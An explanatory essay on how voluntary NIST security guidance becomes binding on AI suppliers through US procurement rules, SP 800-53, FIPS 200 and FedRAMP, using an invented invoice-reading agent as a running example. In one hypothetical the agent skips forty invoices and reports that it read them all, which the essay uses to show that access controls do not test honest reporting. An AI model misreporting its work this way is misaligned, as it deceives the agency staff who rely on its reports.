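# How voluntary technical guidance becomes binding on AI suppliers through US government procurement

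## How a recommendation becomes a contractor's duty

US federal agencies publish a great deal of technical advice on computer security, and private firms are free to ignore nearly all of it. Some of it later becomes binding when a regulation or contract cites it. A company that wants to sell to the government must then follow the advice, show that it does, and answer for any false statement about its compliance. Here, "guidance" means a published technical recommendation that creates no legal duty by itself. A "binding requirement" is a duty that carries a consequence for failing to meet it, such as a lost contract, a refused authorization or a lawsuit.

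Procurement matters because the US government buys so much. The White House's Office of Management and Budget calls the government "the world's largest buyer" (OMB, 2026), and the government's purchasing terms can shape products that Congress has never regulated. Agencies now buy AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal with limited human direction, and federal bodies have begun to publish guidance on securing them. When does such guidance become binding on suppliers, and which safety properties become mandatory as a result? A safety property is a feature of an AI system or its operation that lowers the chance of harm, such as limited access, traceable actions or honest reporting.

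### NIST and the people its publications bind

Most of the guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the Department of Commerce that works on measurement and technical standards. Its computer-security advice appears mainly in the Special Publication (SP) 800 series, which began in 1990. NIST explains that organizations outside the federal government adopt these documents voluntarily unless a contract obliges them to. It also warns that "shall" in a publication marks what a reader must do to implement the document correctly, and does not mean that any law requires the reader to implement it.

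NIST also writes a smaller set of formal standards under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), and its answers to common questions state that federal agencies cannot waive them. On the same page, NIST says that private companies with government contracts must comply with FISMA too, which is too broad if read literally. The statute's definition of a federal information system, which NIST quotes elsewhere, includes systems that a contractor uses or operates for an agency. A firm that runs a system on the government's behalf therefore falls under the agency's own security duties. If a firm only keeps government information on its own computers, the government has to impose security duties through a contract clause instead. Either case could apply to an AI agent, depending on who operates it.

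### The five steps

1. An agency publishes guidance. Suppliers owe nothing yet.
2. A binding instrument cites the guidance. The instrument may be a statute, a regulation, a White House memorandum or a contract clause.
3. A contract or an authorization applies the instrument to a particular supplier. An authorization to operate is an agency official's written acceptance of a system's risk, without which the agency may not run the system.
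4. Someone checks compliance: the supplier itself, the agency or an outside assessor.
5. A penalty follows failure. The agency may refuse the authorization, award the contract to someone else or end it early, and the Justice Department may sue.

The process can fail at any step. If OMB issues a memorandum but no contracting officer turns it into a clause, suppliers take on no new duty. The requirements that reach suppliers also usually cover less than the original document. Assessors work with controls, which are specific safeguards they can check, such as a limit on an account's access rights. Advice that nobody can restate as a control is less likely to get past step two.

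### Who controls each instrument

| Instrument | Who controls it | Public comment before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the President | None; Congress follows its own procedure |
| Executive order | The President | None |
| OMB memorandum | OMB | Usually none, though OMB sometimes invites comments on a draft |
| Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) | The FAR Council | Yes, for changes with significant outside effects or costs |
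| Agency supplement to the FAR | The head of that agency | Yes, on the same test |
| Class deviation | The agency head, sometimes with the FAR Council's approval | In practice, often none |
| Single contract | The contracting officer and the supplier | None |

Executive orders and OMB memoranda mostly instruct agencies, and they affect a supplier only once an agency has written a clause. The clauses are in the FAR, the common rulebook for purchases by executive agencies. The FAR Council writes the rulebook. Its members are the Administrator for Federal Procurement Policy and the heads of the Department of Defense (DoD), the General Services Administration (GSA) and NASA. Agencies add their own supplements, including DoD's DFARS and the GSAR, which belongs to GSA, a buyer for much of the government. Only a contracting officer can sign a contract for the government, and according to the Department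 of Energy's *Federal Acquisition Regulations System* (2025), a copy of the FAR's rewritten first part, these officers have "wide latitude to exercise business judgment".

*Publication of proposed regulations*, a statute in the U.S. Code, requires agencies to seek comment on any procurement policy, regulation, procedure or form that concerns the spending of appropriated funds and has either a significant effect outside the agency or a significant cost for contractors. Such a rule may not take effect until 60 days after the agency publishes it for comment, or 30 days if there are compelling reasons to act sooner. The comment period must last at least 30 days. In urgent and compelling circumstances, an official may waive these requirements, but the rule is then temporary and the agency must take comments for 30 days after publishing it.

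A class deviation is faster. The FAR (2026) defines a deviation as using a clause inconsistent with the FAR, changing a FAR clause's wording without authority to do so, or omitting a clause that the FAR prescribes. A class deviation is one that affects more than one contract action. Under the codified text, the head of a civilian agency, or a designee, can approve a class deviation after consulting the chair of a council of civilian agencies, and can skip the consultation if time is short. The 2025 rewrite instead sends most agency-specific class deviations to the FAR Council. If the Council doesn't respond within five business days, the agency may go ahead.

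It is unclear whether the comment statute allows this, because a class deviation that imposes costly new security duties looks much like a procurement "policy" with a significant cost to contractors. Agencies have nonetheless used deviations first and taken comments afterwards on a very large scale. In 2025 the FAR Council began rewriting the whole FAR by issuing model class deviations, which virtually all agencies adopted. It published the first four proposed rules for comment only on 23 June 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). GSA did the same with its own supplement. Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, told GSA staff to use the new text as a deviation and promised formal rulemaking with comment later. GSA also used a class deviation in 2026 for its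 clause on buying AI.

A deviation can also remain in force indefinitely. DoD's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a class deviation on information and supply-chain security, took effect on 1 February 2026 and stands until DoD rescinds it or writes it into the regulations. Under the overhaul's 2025 text, ordinary FAR sections that no statute requires would lapse after four years unless the FAR Council renewed them. According to Wiley, the June 2026 proposal would instead have the Council periodically ask the public which clauses to drop, and a clause would stay until a new rulemaking removed it.

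New requirements also reach individual contracts slowly. By default, a FAR change applies to solicitations (the government's invitations to bid) that agencies issue on or after its effective date. To add the change to an existing contract, a contracting officer has to offer the supplier "appropriate consideration", meaning something in return.

### Fixed editions and current editions

Incorporation by reference makes an outside document part of a rule without reprinting it. For federal regulations, the drafting rule *What is the proper language of incorporation?* (eCFR, the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations) requires an agency to use the words "incorporated by reference" and to give the document's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number. The agency must also tell readers that the document is a requirement and explain where to get a copy. A companion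 provision (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018) limits the incorporation to the approved edition, so later revisions are not included.

The limit is sensible because if a regulation adopted every future revision in advance, NIST would change contractors' legal duties each time it revised the document. NIST revises its documents often. According to NIST, it issued a minor release of SP 800-53, its main catalog of security controls, in August 2025, five years after the edition it amended. NIST does take public comments on its drafts, but commenters are responding to voluntary advice rather than a proposed rule.

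Contract clauses have sometimes left the edition of the guidance open. The main defence clause on the subject, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) in the DFARS, requires contractors to follow SP 800-171, NIST's guidance for protecting controlled unclassified information (CUI) on contractors' own systems. CUI is government information that is not classified but that law or policy still protects. Contractors must follow the edition "in effect at the time the solicitation is issued", unless the contracting officer authorizes another. Under that wording, the edition stays the same for the life of each contract, but later solicitations require any newer edition NIST has published by then.

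In spring 2024 this became a practical problem, because NIST was about to publish Revision 3. On 2 May DoD issued a class deviation, effective immediately, that specified Revision 2. Wiley's lawyers welcomed the certainty in *Not So Fast, NIST* (2024), having long doubted that a clause could lawfully track a changing document. DoD said that industry and its own supporting mechanisms needed more time, but it also disliked some of the new content. Revision 3 left blanks in certain requirements for agencies or other organizations to fill in. Such flexibility is useful in guidance, but a contract needs the blanks filled, and DoD's chief information officer objected that contracting officers could not possibly do this for some 100,000 contracts a year.

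When a contract cites a fixed edition of the guidance, suppliers can plan and assessors can train against one text. It also creates lock-in, meaning that a requirement remains after its technical basis has changed, because contracts, tools and assessors depend on it. Citing whichever edition is current avoids lock-in, but it commits suppliers to future requirements that nobody has presented to them.

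### Flow-down to subcontractors

Flow-down is the duty of a prime contractor, the firm that signs with the government, to pass a contract term on to its subcontractors. The DFARS clause must go "without alteration" into subcontracts for operationally critical support and those that involve covered defence information, even if the subcontractor sells an ordinary commercial product. DoD narrowed this requirement in the Federal Register (2016), clarifying that the clause need flow down only when a subcontractor needs the protected information to do its work. The prime contractor decides whether it does, and may consult the contracting officer.

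Under the same clause, a contractor that stores covered defence information with an outside cloud service must also ensure that the service meets security requirements equivalent to a set level of FedRAMP, the government's scheme for authorizing cloud products. This matters for AI because many firms that sell agents build them on another company's model and run them on a third company's servers. A duty that stops at the prime contractor may therefore miss the company that needs to apply the safeguard.

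### Checking, and lying about it

In a self-assessment, the supplier compares its own systems with the requirement. A notice on govinfo describes DoD's standard scoring method for SP 800-171. The score reflects the requirements that a contractor has not yet implemented, and an assessment can be Basic, Medium or High. At the Basic level, the contractor scores itself. Self-assessment is quick and inexpensive, but the contractor has an incentive to give itself a good score.

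An attestation is a supplier's signed statement that it meets a requirement. It adds no new evidence, but it gives the government a named person and a claim that is either true or false. Sometimes submitting a bid is enough. Under a defence provision in the eCFR, a bidder represents by submitting its offer that it will implement SP 800-171. However, agencies cannot ask for signed certifications at will. Under the rewritten FAR, in the Department of Energy copy, the regulation may not require a certification from a contractor unless a specific provision of procurement law allows it.

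In a third-party assessment, an accredited outside body, rather than the supplier, checks whether the requirements are met. This is the most credible of these checks and the most expensive, and it works only if enough assessors know how to do the necessary testing.

The False Claims Act, a statute from 1863, backs all of these requirements. A firm is liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the government, or knowingly makes a false statement that is material to such a claim. "Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, and the government need not prove an intent to defraud. A liable firm pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. A private person, often an employee, may sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, generally 15 to 30 per cent. Contractors have already paid settlements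 over alleged failures to meet SP 800-171.

Most disputes of this kind depend on whether the requirement the firm broke was material, meaning important enough to matter legally. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court accepted that a bill can be false by omission if the firm makes specific representations about what it supplied but doesn't disclose that it broke a material requirement. The Court also set a demanding test for materiality. If the government knows of a breach and pays in full anyway, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that writes a security clause, learns that suppliers ignore it and keeps paying them may therefore weaken its own later lawsuit.

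### An invented example

Suppose a thirty-person firm sells an agency an AI agent that reads suppliers' invoices and drafts payment entries for the finance office. NIST recommends that an agent's account have only the access rights its task needs. The firm's engineers read the recommendation and agree with it but don't act on it, which is lawful.

In March the agency issues a class deviation with a clause that requires suppliers of AI agents to implement the January edition of this recommendation. In April a contracting officer puts the clause into a solicitation. The firm bids, wins and signs the contract. The clause has a flow-down paragraph, so the firm must get the same promise from the company that hosts the agent.

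An agency official has to sign an authorization to operate before the agent can start work, and wants to see evidence first. The firm lists every permission the agent holds and the reason for each. The agent needs to read invoices and write draft entries, but not to approve payments or open personnel files. The chief executive signs an attestation confirming this. An outside assessor then instructs the agent to open a personnel file, sees that the system blocks the attempt, and finds the refusal in the log.

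Suppose that in June an engineer gives the agent administrator rights for a demonstration and forgets to remove them. If the firm took reasonable care but missed the mistake, it has still broken its contract, and the agency can demand a repair or end the contract. If the chief executive learns of the mistake, renews the attestation anyway and sends twelve more monthly bills, the firm may be liable under the False Claims Act. If a court found it liable and put the government's loss at $200,000, the firm would owe $600,000 plus up to twelve penalties.

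Nobody in this example has checked whether the agent truthfully reports what it did with the invoices. NIST's recommendation was about access, so the agency's clause was too, and the assessor tested only what the clause required.

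## SP 800-53: a control catalog that law made mandatory for federal agencies

NIST published the first edition of SP 800-53 in February 2005 as *Recommended Security Controls for Federal Information Systems*. In March 2006, a federal standard required agencies to use it, although the title still included the word "recommended". Guidance can become binding on agencies in this way without a contract clause, but it binds suppliers only through the agencies.

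### The sentence that binds

Congress started the process in December 2002 with the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA, an abbreviation also used for the 2014 law that updated it). The act required every agency to run a security program for its systems, including any that a contractor manages. It also called for two federal standards, one to rate systems by risk and one to set minimum requirements for each rating.

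NIST drafts such standards, but the power to impose them belongs to the Secretary of Commerce under the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities for Federal information systems standards* (40 U.S.C. 11331). That section makes standards that set minimum security requirements "compulsory and binding". The President may disapprove or modify a standard but may not delegate that power. Before 2002 the Secretary could waive a standard that would damage an agency's mission or finances, but Congress removed that power when it rewrote the section.

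The Secretary approved the rating standard, Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, in February 2004. NIST released a draft of FIPS 200, on minimum requirements, for public comment in July 2005 (Federal Register, 2006). The Secretary approved it in March 2006 and gave agencies a year to comply.

Section 4 of FIPS 200, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), makes the catalog binding. Under it, agencies "must employ all security controls in the respective security control baselines" of SP 800-53, unless the catalog's own guidance allows an exception. A baseline is the set of controls for a system of a given risk level. SP 800-53 therefore binds agencies only because the statute requires them to follow FIPS 200, which in turn requires them to use the baselines. Auditors sometimes blur the distinction between standards and guidelines.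 The accountants who audited CIGIE, the council of federal inspectors general, for fiscal year 2025 wrote that FISMA makes both mandatory, but section 11331 applies the words "compulsory and binding" only to standards.

Federal agencies must use the catalog, including for systems that contractors run for them. NIST's *Announcing Approval of FIPS 200* excludes classified information and national security systems, such as those that control weapons. FIPS 200 only encourages state governments and operators of critical infrastructure to consider using it. A firm that only sells software to an agency may never have to deal with the catalog.

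FIPS 200 also requires agencies to use the most current version of SP 800-53 and gives them up to a year to adopt each change. NIST can therefore change agencies' duties by revising its own document. DoD refused to accept this arrangement for its contractors in 2024, but it is easier to defend for agencies, which have no fixed-price contracts to renegotiate. In practice, NIST has been more lenient than the standard. When it issued a patch to the catalog in 2023, it let organizations already using the fifth revision postpone the changes.

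### From a rating to an authorization

An agency begins by rating the system. FIPS 199 asks how much harm would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the answer for each is low (a limited adverse effect), moderate (a serious one) or high (a severe or catastrophic one). The system as a whole takes the highest of the three ratings, because a failure in one usually damages the others. Take the invented invoice-reading agent from the previous section. A leak of suppliers' bank details would be serious, and so would a false payment entry, but the finance office could manage for a day without the agent. Its rating would be:

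{(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, moderate), (availability, low)}

That makes it a moderate-impact system, so the agency must start from the moderate baseline. cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map* counts the current contents as follows, including enhancements (additions that strengthen a control).

| Baseline | All controls and enhancements | Access control | Audit and accountability |
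|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 149 | 11 | 10 |
| Moderate | 287 | 39 | 16 |
| High | 370 | 46 | 25 |
| Privacy | 96 | 2 | 4 |

The privacy baseline applies regardless of the system's impact level. The agency then tailors its baseline, adjusting the controls to the system within limits that NIST sets. Senior officials must approve the result, and the agency must record it in a security plan. The baseline controls are therefore mandatory as a default, but agencies can make documented exceptions.

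Next, assessors check whether the controls work. A senior official reads the results and decides whether to sign the authorization to operate. The agency must then monitor the controls for as long as the system runs.

### Least privilege, and what an assessor does with it

FIPS 200, issued in 2006, requires agencies to limit access to authorized users and to "processes acting on behalf of authorized users". Its glossary counts an authorized process as a user. The standard therefore covers an AI agent that logs in to an agency's systems.

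The catalog's control AC-6, least privilege, states this general duty more exactly. A user, or a process working for one, should have only the access that its assigned tasks need. SP 800-53A, the companion guide for assessors, breaks each control into points to verify by examining records, interviewing staff and testing the system. The invoice agent's blocked attempt to open a personnel file was a test of this kind. An assessor could also compare the agent's permissions with its tasks and ask the administrator why each was granted, and none of these checks requires judging the model's character.

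The list in myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* omits AC-6 from the low baseline and first includes it at moderate. An agency that rates an agent's system low must still enforce whatever permissions it has approved, but the baseline does not require it to keep those permissions to a minimum. Whether that requirement applies depends on the rating, which officials set before they select any controls.

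Only controls in a baseline are compulsory, and many controls in the catalog are not in any baseline. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* lists three controls and enhancements on software development and updates that NIST added in August 2025 without changing the baselines. Agencies may adopt these additions, but FIPS 200 does not require them to. If NIST wrote a control for AI agents, it could likewise remain optional for years.

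### Overlays

An overlay adapts a baseline to a particular technology, group of users or setting. It can add or remove controls, fill in values that the catalog leaves open, or explain how a general control applies to unusual equipment. The fourth revision introduced overlays in 2013, according to *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5*, a guide by the software vendor SaltyCloud. NIST keeps a public repository of them.

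FIPS 200 predates overlays by seven years and doesn't mention them, so publication alone cannot make an overlay compulsory. Somebody with authority over the system has to adopt it. The clearest legal route is section 11331, which lets the head of an agency impose stricter security standards than the Secretary's, provided that they contain at least the compulsory ones. An overlay that only adds controls fits that description, but one that removes controls would have to rely on the tailoring guidance. An official could also refuse to authorize a system until its owner applies the overlay, or a contracting officer could write it into a contract. FedRAMP makes its own selection from the same catalog for cloud products. The overlays that NIST plans for AI systems would start out voluntary, like any other overlay.

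### Did the mandate improve security?

Inspectors general, the independent auditors inside agencies, rate their agency's security program every year, and the results for large agencies are poor. *Cybersecurity* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that only 8 of 23 large civilian agencies had effective programs in fiscal year 2022, though that was the most in six years. Earlier GAO data show five to seven effective programs in each year from 2017 to 2020, and FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’* puts the 2021 figure at five.

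CIGIE's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023* (2024) is more favorable than GAO's assessment. It found effective programs at a steady 60 per cent of agencies, with maturity rising in nearly every area. The findings probably differ because CIGIE looked across the whole government while GAO counted only the large civilian agencies. Results also vary widely between agencies. For fiscal year 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Inspector General (EPA OIG) rated the agency's program "managed and measurable", the fourth level of a five-level scale. In the same year, the Small Business Administration fell short in nine of ten areas. It had written policies but "has not consistently implemented them", according to its inspector general, as quoted by FedScoop.

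It is hard to conclude much about security itself from these ratings, because they measure how well an agency manages its program and no comparable group of agencies went without the mandate. The ratings are also imprecise. GAO found that inspectors general had worked from unclear instructions, and both they and the agencies told GAO that some of the metrics were not useful. Incident counts are hard to interpret too, because an agency that improves its detection will report more incidents. Agencies reported 32,211 in fiscal year 2023, up 9.9 per cent and mostly minor, according to ExecutiveGov's *Latest FISMA report shows increase in cyber incident reports in FY 2023*. ExecutiveGov also reported that officials at all 24 large agencies that GAO interviewed said FISMA had helped, though these officials were not disinterested. The record supports the modest claim that the mandate gave agencies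 a common set of procedures, which most large agencies still don't carry out well.

One reason may be that little happens to an agency that fails. In September 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that more than 75 per cent of civilian agencies had missed the deadline in a binding directive on cloud security. Starks (2026) explains in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which issued the directive, has no power to compel agencies to comply. The same month, GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) found that only 7 of 22 agencies had met all of OMB's requirements for an inventory of networked devices, two years after the first deadline. OMB had last updated those requirements in January 2025 and issued nothing to cover fiscal year 2026.

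Even finding out whether an agency complied can be difficult. GAO spent 18 months examining how the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had handled data at six agencies. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that four of them gave incomplete information and two did not engage with the audit. GAO could not establish whether the agencies had followed their security rules, and two of the six disputed its authority to ask, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A supplier that withheld information from an audit in this way could lose its contract.

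### The complaint about paperwork

Critics have long said that the process rewards producing documents more than securing systems. In September 2025 the Department of War (2025), as DoD now calls itself, said that its own version had been "overly reliant on static checklists and manual processes" and had left defence systems vulnerable. It announced a replacement that would use automated checks, live dashboards and continuous monitoring instead of one-time assessments. The department gave no measurements of how either process performed.

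Price (2025), in *Understanding the DoD's New Cyber Security Risk Management Construct (CSRMC)*, answers that NIST's guidance contained the remedy from the start, in a structure that manages risk for the whole organization, for each mission and for each system. FIPS 200 partly supports this, since it has required agencies to monitor controls "on an ongoing basis" since 2006. OMB later encouraged agencies to move their annual evaluations towards continuous assessment, according to OMB and CIGIE's *FY 2025 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025). But if agencies still needed that encouragement after fifteen years, the original requirement plainly hadn't worked. Agencies can show an auditor a finished security plan much more easily than they can show that they regularly check their logs.

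NIST has made the catalog quicker to change. It took public comments on the 2023 patch for only two weeks, and it now accepts suggestions for new controls at any time. The faster process addresses outdated controls, but not agencies' failure to implement current ones.

### What a control can express

FIPS 200 defines security controls by what they protect: confidentiality (only authorized people can see information), integrity (nobody improperly changes or destroys it) and availability (people can get it when they need it). An AI agent can do harm without an obvious breach of any of these. Suppose the invoice agent skips forty invoices and reports that it has read them all. Nobody has stolen, altered or blocked anything. One could call the false report a failure of integrity, since the definition extends to authenticity, but AC-6 and related controls restrict who may write a record without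 testing whether the record is true.

The catalog's scope can grow, though slowly. NIST added privacy controls in an appendix in 2013 and moved them into the main catalog in 2020, fifteen years after the first edition. The 2020 revision also added a family of controls for supply-chain risk.

The law also restricts the form of a control. Under the U.S. Code, NIST's standards may not require specific products or technical solutions, and they must allow alternatives that give equivalent protection. A control therefore has to require a result or an activity, in terms that an assessor can check on very different systems. "Trace each action to the user who took it" is a good example, and FIPS 200 contains a requirement much like it. Assessors could not yet check a control such as "the agent reports its work honestly", because there is no agreement on what evidence would be enough.

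A vague property can still become a requirement, however. FIPS 200 also requires agencies to ensure that people in positions of responsibility are "trustworthy" and meet established security criteria. Assessors cannot measure trustworthiness directly, but they can check that the agency set criteria, such as a background check, and applied them to everyone in those positions. Before a similar requirement could work for AI agents, someone would have to write an equivalent of the background check.

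## FedRAMP: the same catalog applied to commercial cloud services

When an agency moves its accounts to a commercial cloud service, the supplier runs the computers but the agency keeps its legal duty to secure the information. Agencies that wanted the same service used to repeat each other's security assessments. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets them share one assessment, based on controls from SP 800-53. A cloud company that wants to hold agencies' data usually has to take part, although no law obliges it to.

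### From a memorandum to a statute

FedRAMP began in December 2011, when the Federal Chief Information Officer, an OMB official, issued the memorandum *Security Authorization of Information Systems in Cloud Computing Environments*. In it, VanRoekel (2011) ordered agencies to use the program whenever they authorized a cloud service and to make sure their contracts required the provider to comply. Companies became bound through those contracts. A council of agency chief information officers released the first shared set of controls on 6 January 2012, according to *FedRAMP security requirements benchmark IT reform* (2012).

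Agencies had two years from June 2012 to make their existing cloud services comply with FedRAMP, but GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) found that nine large agencies were still using unauthorized services in the first quarter of fiscal year 2023. GAO blamed this partly on OMB, which required agencies to use FedRAMP but didn't adequately monitor whether they did.

Congress put the program into law with the FedRAMP Authorization Act of 23 December 2022, and in July 2024 OMB replaced the 2011 memorandum with M-24-15, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024). The new memorandum explains the act's most important provision, the presumption of adequacy. If a service has a FedRAMP authorization at a given impact level, an agency must presume that the security assessment is adequate for its use of the service at that level or below. The agency can depart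 from the presumption if it has a "demonstrable need" for more security or finds the assessment substantially deficient, and it must record its reasons for finding a deficiency. Agency heads still decide which risks to accept.

Young also barred agencies from making FedRAMP authorization a condition of winning a contract unless enough authorized vendors exist for real competition or an exception to the competition rules applies. A new supplier can therefore sometimes win the contract first and seek authorization afterwards.

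### An authorization, step by step

Suppose the firm offers its invoice-reading agent as a cloud service. On the traditional path, called Rev5 after the fifth revision of SP 800-53, the firm would take these steps, most of which GAO describes.

1. The firm finds a sponsor, an agency that wants the product and will lead the review. It may also hire an assessor for a preliminary check.
2. The firm completes a system security plan, which describes the system's security requirements and the controls that meet them.
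3. An independent assessor, which FedRAMP calls a third-party assessment organization, tests the controls and reports the results.
4. The firm writes a plan for fixing the weaknesses that the assessor found.
5. The agency reviews all of this and signs an authorization to operate. FedRAMP's office then does its own review and lists the service as authorized.
6. A second agency reads the same documents and signs its own authorization. It doesn't simply adopt the first agency's decision.
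7. The firm sends in periodic security reports and undergoes a reassessment every year.

Until 2024 a provider could instead apply to a board made up of the chief information officers of DoD, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA. The board accepted only the services it judged most in demand, so most of the others needed a sponsor.

### What it costs and how long it takes

The estimates come from parties with different interests. GAO collected costs from agencies and providers by questionnaire. FedRAMP (2025) published durations in a review of its own year, so it had a reason to stress how bad things had been before. The latest count of services is in GSA's *FSCAC July 27 2026 public meeting agenda and minutes* (2026), a record of the committee that advises FedRAMP.

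| Measure | Estimate | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's cost to sponsor a service, 2020–2022 | $12,000 to $706,000 | Five agencies, for GAO |
| Provider's cost, 2020–2022 | $300,000 to $3.7 million | Eight providers, for GAO |
| Whole process for a new service, late 2024 | 2 to 3 years | FedRAMP |
| FedRAMP's final stage, late 2024 | More than a year | FedRAMP |
| FedRAMP's final stage, September 2025 | Under 30 days | FedRAMP |
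| Authorized services, April 2023 | 300 | FedRAMP's data, reported by GAO |
| Authorized services, late 2024 | Just over 350 | FedRAMP |
| Authorized services, July 2026 | 590 | FedRAMP staff, for GSA's committee |

The cost figures don't all measure the same thing. One provider's $367,000 covered only the assessor's fee, while a small business's $3 million also covered staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. The fall to under 30 days is progress, but it applies only to FedRAMP's own review, after the provider and its sponsor have done most of the work. The number of services is also uncertain, because a FedRAMP contact test covered 662 offerings in the same month as the count of 590.

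The government knows little about what assessments cost. The 2022 act requires FedRAMP to review assessors' costs regularly, so in January 2026 it proposed that providers and assessors report them. Commenters objected that the prices were private business information, and some warned that companies might falsify their reports. In *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026), FedRAMP announced that it had dropped the idea and would rely on the limited information already public.

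### Who gains and who is shut out

FedRAMP is hardest on small suppliers. A firm with one product and thirty employees may not be able to spend $1 million before its first federal sale, and it also has to find a sponsor. Four of the providers GAO surveyed said finding one was difficult, because agencies wanted to use their services but didn't want to pay for the sponsorship. Sharing the work among agencies makes FedRAMP worthwhile, but it also gives each agency a reason to wait for another to go first, since the first bears most of the government's cost and every later agency benefits.

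Large companies can also more easily afford to build a separate product for the government. FedRAMP conceded that its requirements had effectively forced providers to build such versions, which cost more and worked less well than the commercial ones. Nearly every service it authorized in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 was a separate government version.

In July 2026, the 216 older services, generally certified in 2020 or earlier, averaged about 9.5 active agency authorizations, compared with 3.4 for the 374 newer ones. Some of this gap would exist under any system, since the older services have had longer to find customers. The figures can't show how much of it comes from the cost of entry.

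Assessors have a conflict of interest, because the provider under assessment chooses and pays them. An assessor known for finding faults may lose business to a more lenient one. Accreditation is meant to limit this, and both the agency and FedRAMP review the assessor's work. Two providers in GAO's survey complained that assessors interpreted the requirements inconsistently. GAO reported no complaints about leniency, but providers would have little reason to complain about a lenient assessor.

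FedRAMP's defenders answer that one assessment serves many customers. The 590 services had 3,320 active agency authorizations in July 2026, an average of 5.6 each, though some had hundreds and others had one or none. The 24 largest civilian and defence agencies together held 1,478 authorizations in April 2023, up from 390 in June 2017. A provider that spent $1 million on its first assessment would be unlikely to pay for five more to serve other agencies.

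This is a good argument for sharing assessments, but nobody has established how much money sharing them saves. GAO concluded that OMB lacked the data to tell whether FedRAMP was reducing costs, and each agency that reuses an assessment still has to do some work of its own. Outsiders also have less evidence now, because FedRAMP stopped publishing reuse figures in its online marketplace in July 2026, according to its change log (FedRAMP, 2026).

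### FedRAMP 20x

In March 2025 FedRAMP announced 20x, a new path intended to replace Rev5 completely. FedRAMP has described a Rev5 assessment as a check at one point in time, based mainly on filed paperwork. Under 20x, a provider must instead meet a set of key security indicators, which are security outcomes demonstrated with evidence, much of it generated automatically and readable by software.

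Anecdotes, a compliance software company, gives backups as an example. Under a Rev5 control, the provider describes its backup and recovery plans, while under the matching indicator it provides evidence that its backups meet its recovery goals and that it keeps testing whether it can restore them. In the first pilot, each provider marked every indicator true, false or partial and attached evidence, and an outside assessor explained how it had checked the submission.

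The current rules have 46 indicators for services at the former Moderate level, now called Class C. At the former Low level, now Class B, 41 of them are compulsory. NIST's moderate baseline has 287 controls and enhancements. An indicator can cover more than a control, so the two sets are hard to compare, and the smaller number doesn't prove that 20x is weaker. At the July meeting, a member of the advisory committee proposed a guide to how the indicators relate to the familiar baselines. Another member doubted that agencies had the tools to use so much machine-readable evidence.

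Two other changes matter at least as much to suppliers. A 20x provider needs no sponsor, because FedRAMP certifies the service first and agencies decide afterwards whether to use it. Providers can also make significant changes without prior approval, which the old process required along with 30 days' notice (Mondaq, *FedRAMP 20x Update on Significant Change Process and Assessment Scope Standards*, 2025). This spares AI suppliers repeated delays, since they may replace the model behind a product several times a year, but agencies lose an opportunity to examine the new model before it goes into use.

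The first pilot, for Low services, drew 26 complete submissions by August 2025, and FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that staff finished reviewing only 13 of them during that phase. A second pilot, for Moderate services, produced its first authorizations in March 2026. FedRAMP released consolidated rules in June, and its *Propelling Change* (2026) said that 20x was "no longer just a pilot". By then FedRAMP had renamed its own approvals "certifications", which helps distinguish them from the authorizations that agencies sign.

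Applications for Classes B and C opened at the end of August. *FedRAMP 20x* (Fitzgerald, 2026), an article for the compliance-software company Secureframe, dates the first Class C certification under the full rules to 29 October 2026. Providers with the most sensitive systems must still use Rev5, because FedRAMP has only proposed requirements for a 20x pilot at that level. According to Fitzgerald, FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications in June 2027, and existing Rev5 certifications will last until at least the end of 2028. It is too early to tell whether agencies will trust 20x certifications as much as Rev5 ones.

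### The priority route for AI services

FedRAMP has twice given AI products a faster route to authorization. The first covered chat interfaces, coding tools, image generators and general-purpose programming interfaces for these three kinds of product, according to GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024). FedRAMP removed the page describing that route in January 2025, citing an executive order that rescinded earlier policies. In August 2025 it opened a narrower route for conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely.

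FedRAMP (2025) set five criteria. The product must have business features such as single sign-on and access rights based on a user's role. It must keep customers' data separate, and nothing a model learns from a customer's data may leave that customer's environment without permission. At least five large agencies must want the product, or the council of chief information officers must recommend it. It must be available through GSA's main purchasing schedule. The provider must be able to meet the requirements for a 20x authorization within two months of acceptance.

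OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise joined the list in September 2025. By November, Perplexity's AI search and research product was one of only two services to have received priority, according to GSA (2025). Priority moved both services up the queue, but they still had to pass an assessment. Perplexity's product received a Low certification in February 2026. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced a Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its programming interface. Perplexity received the full Class C certification in October.

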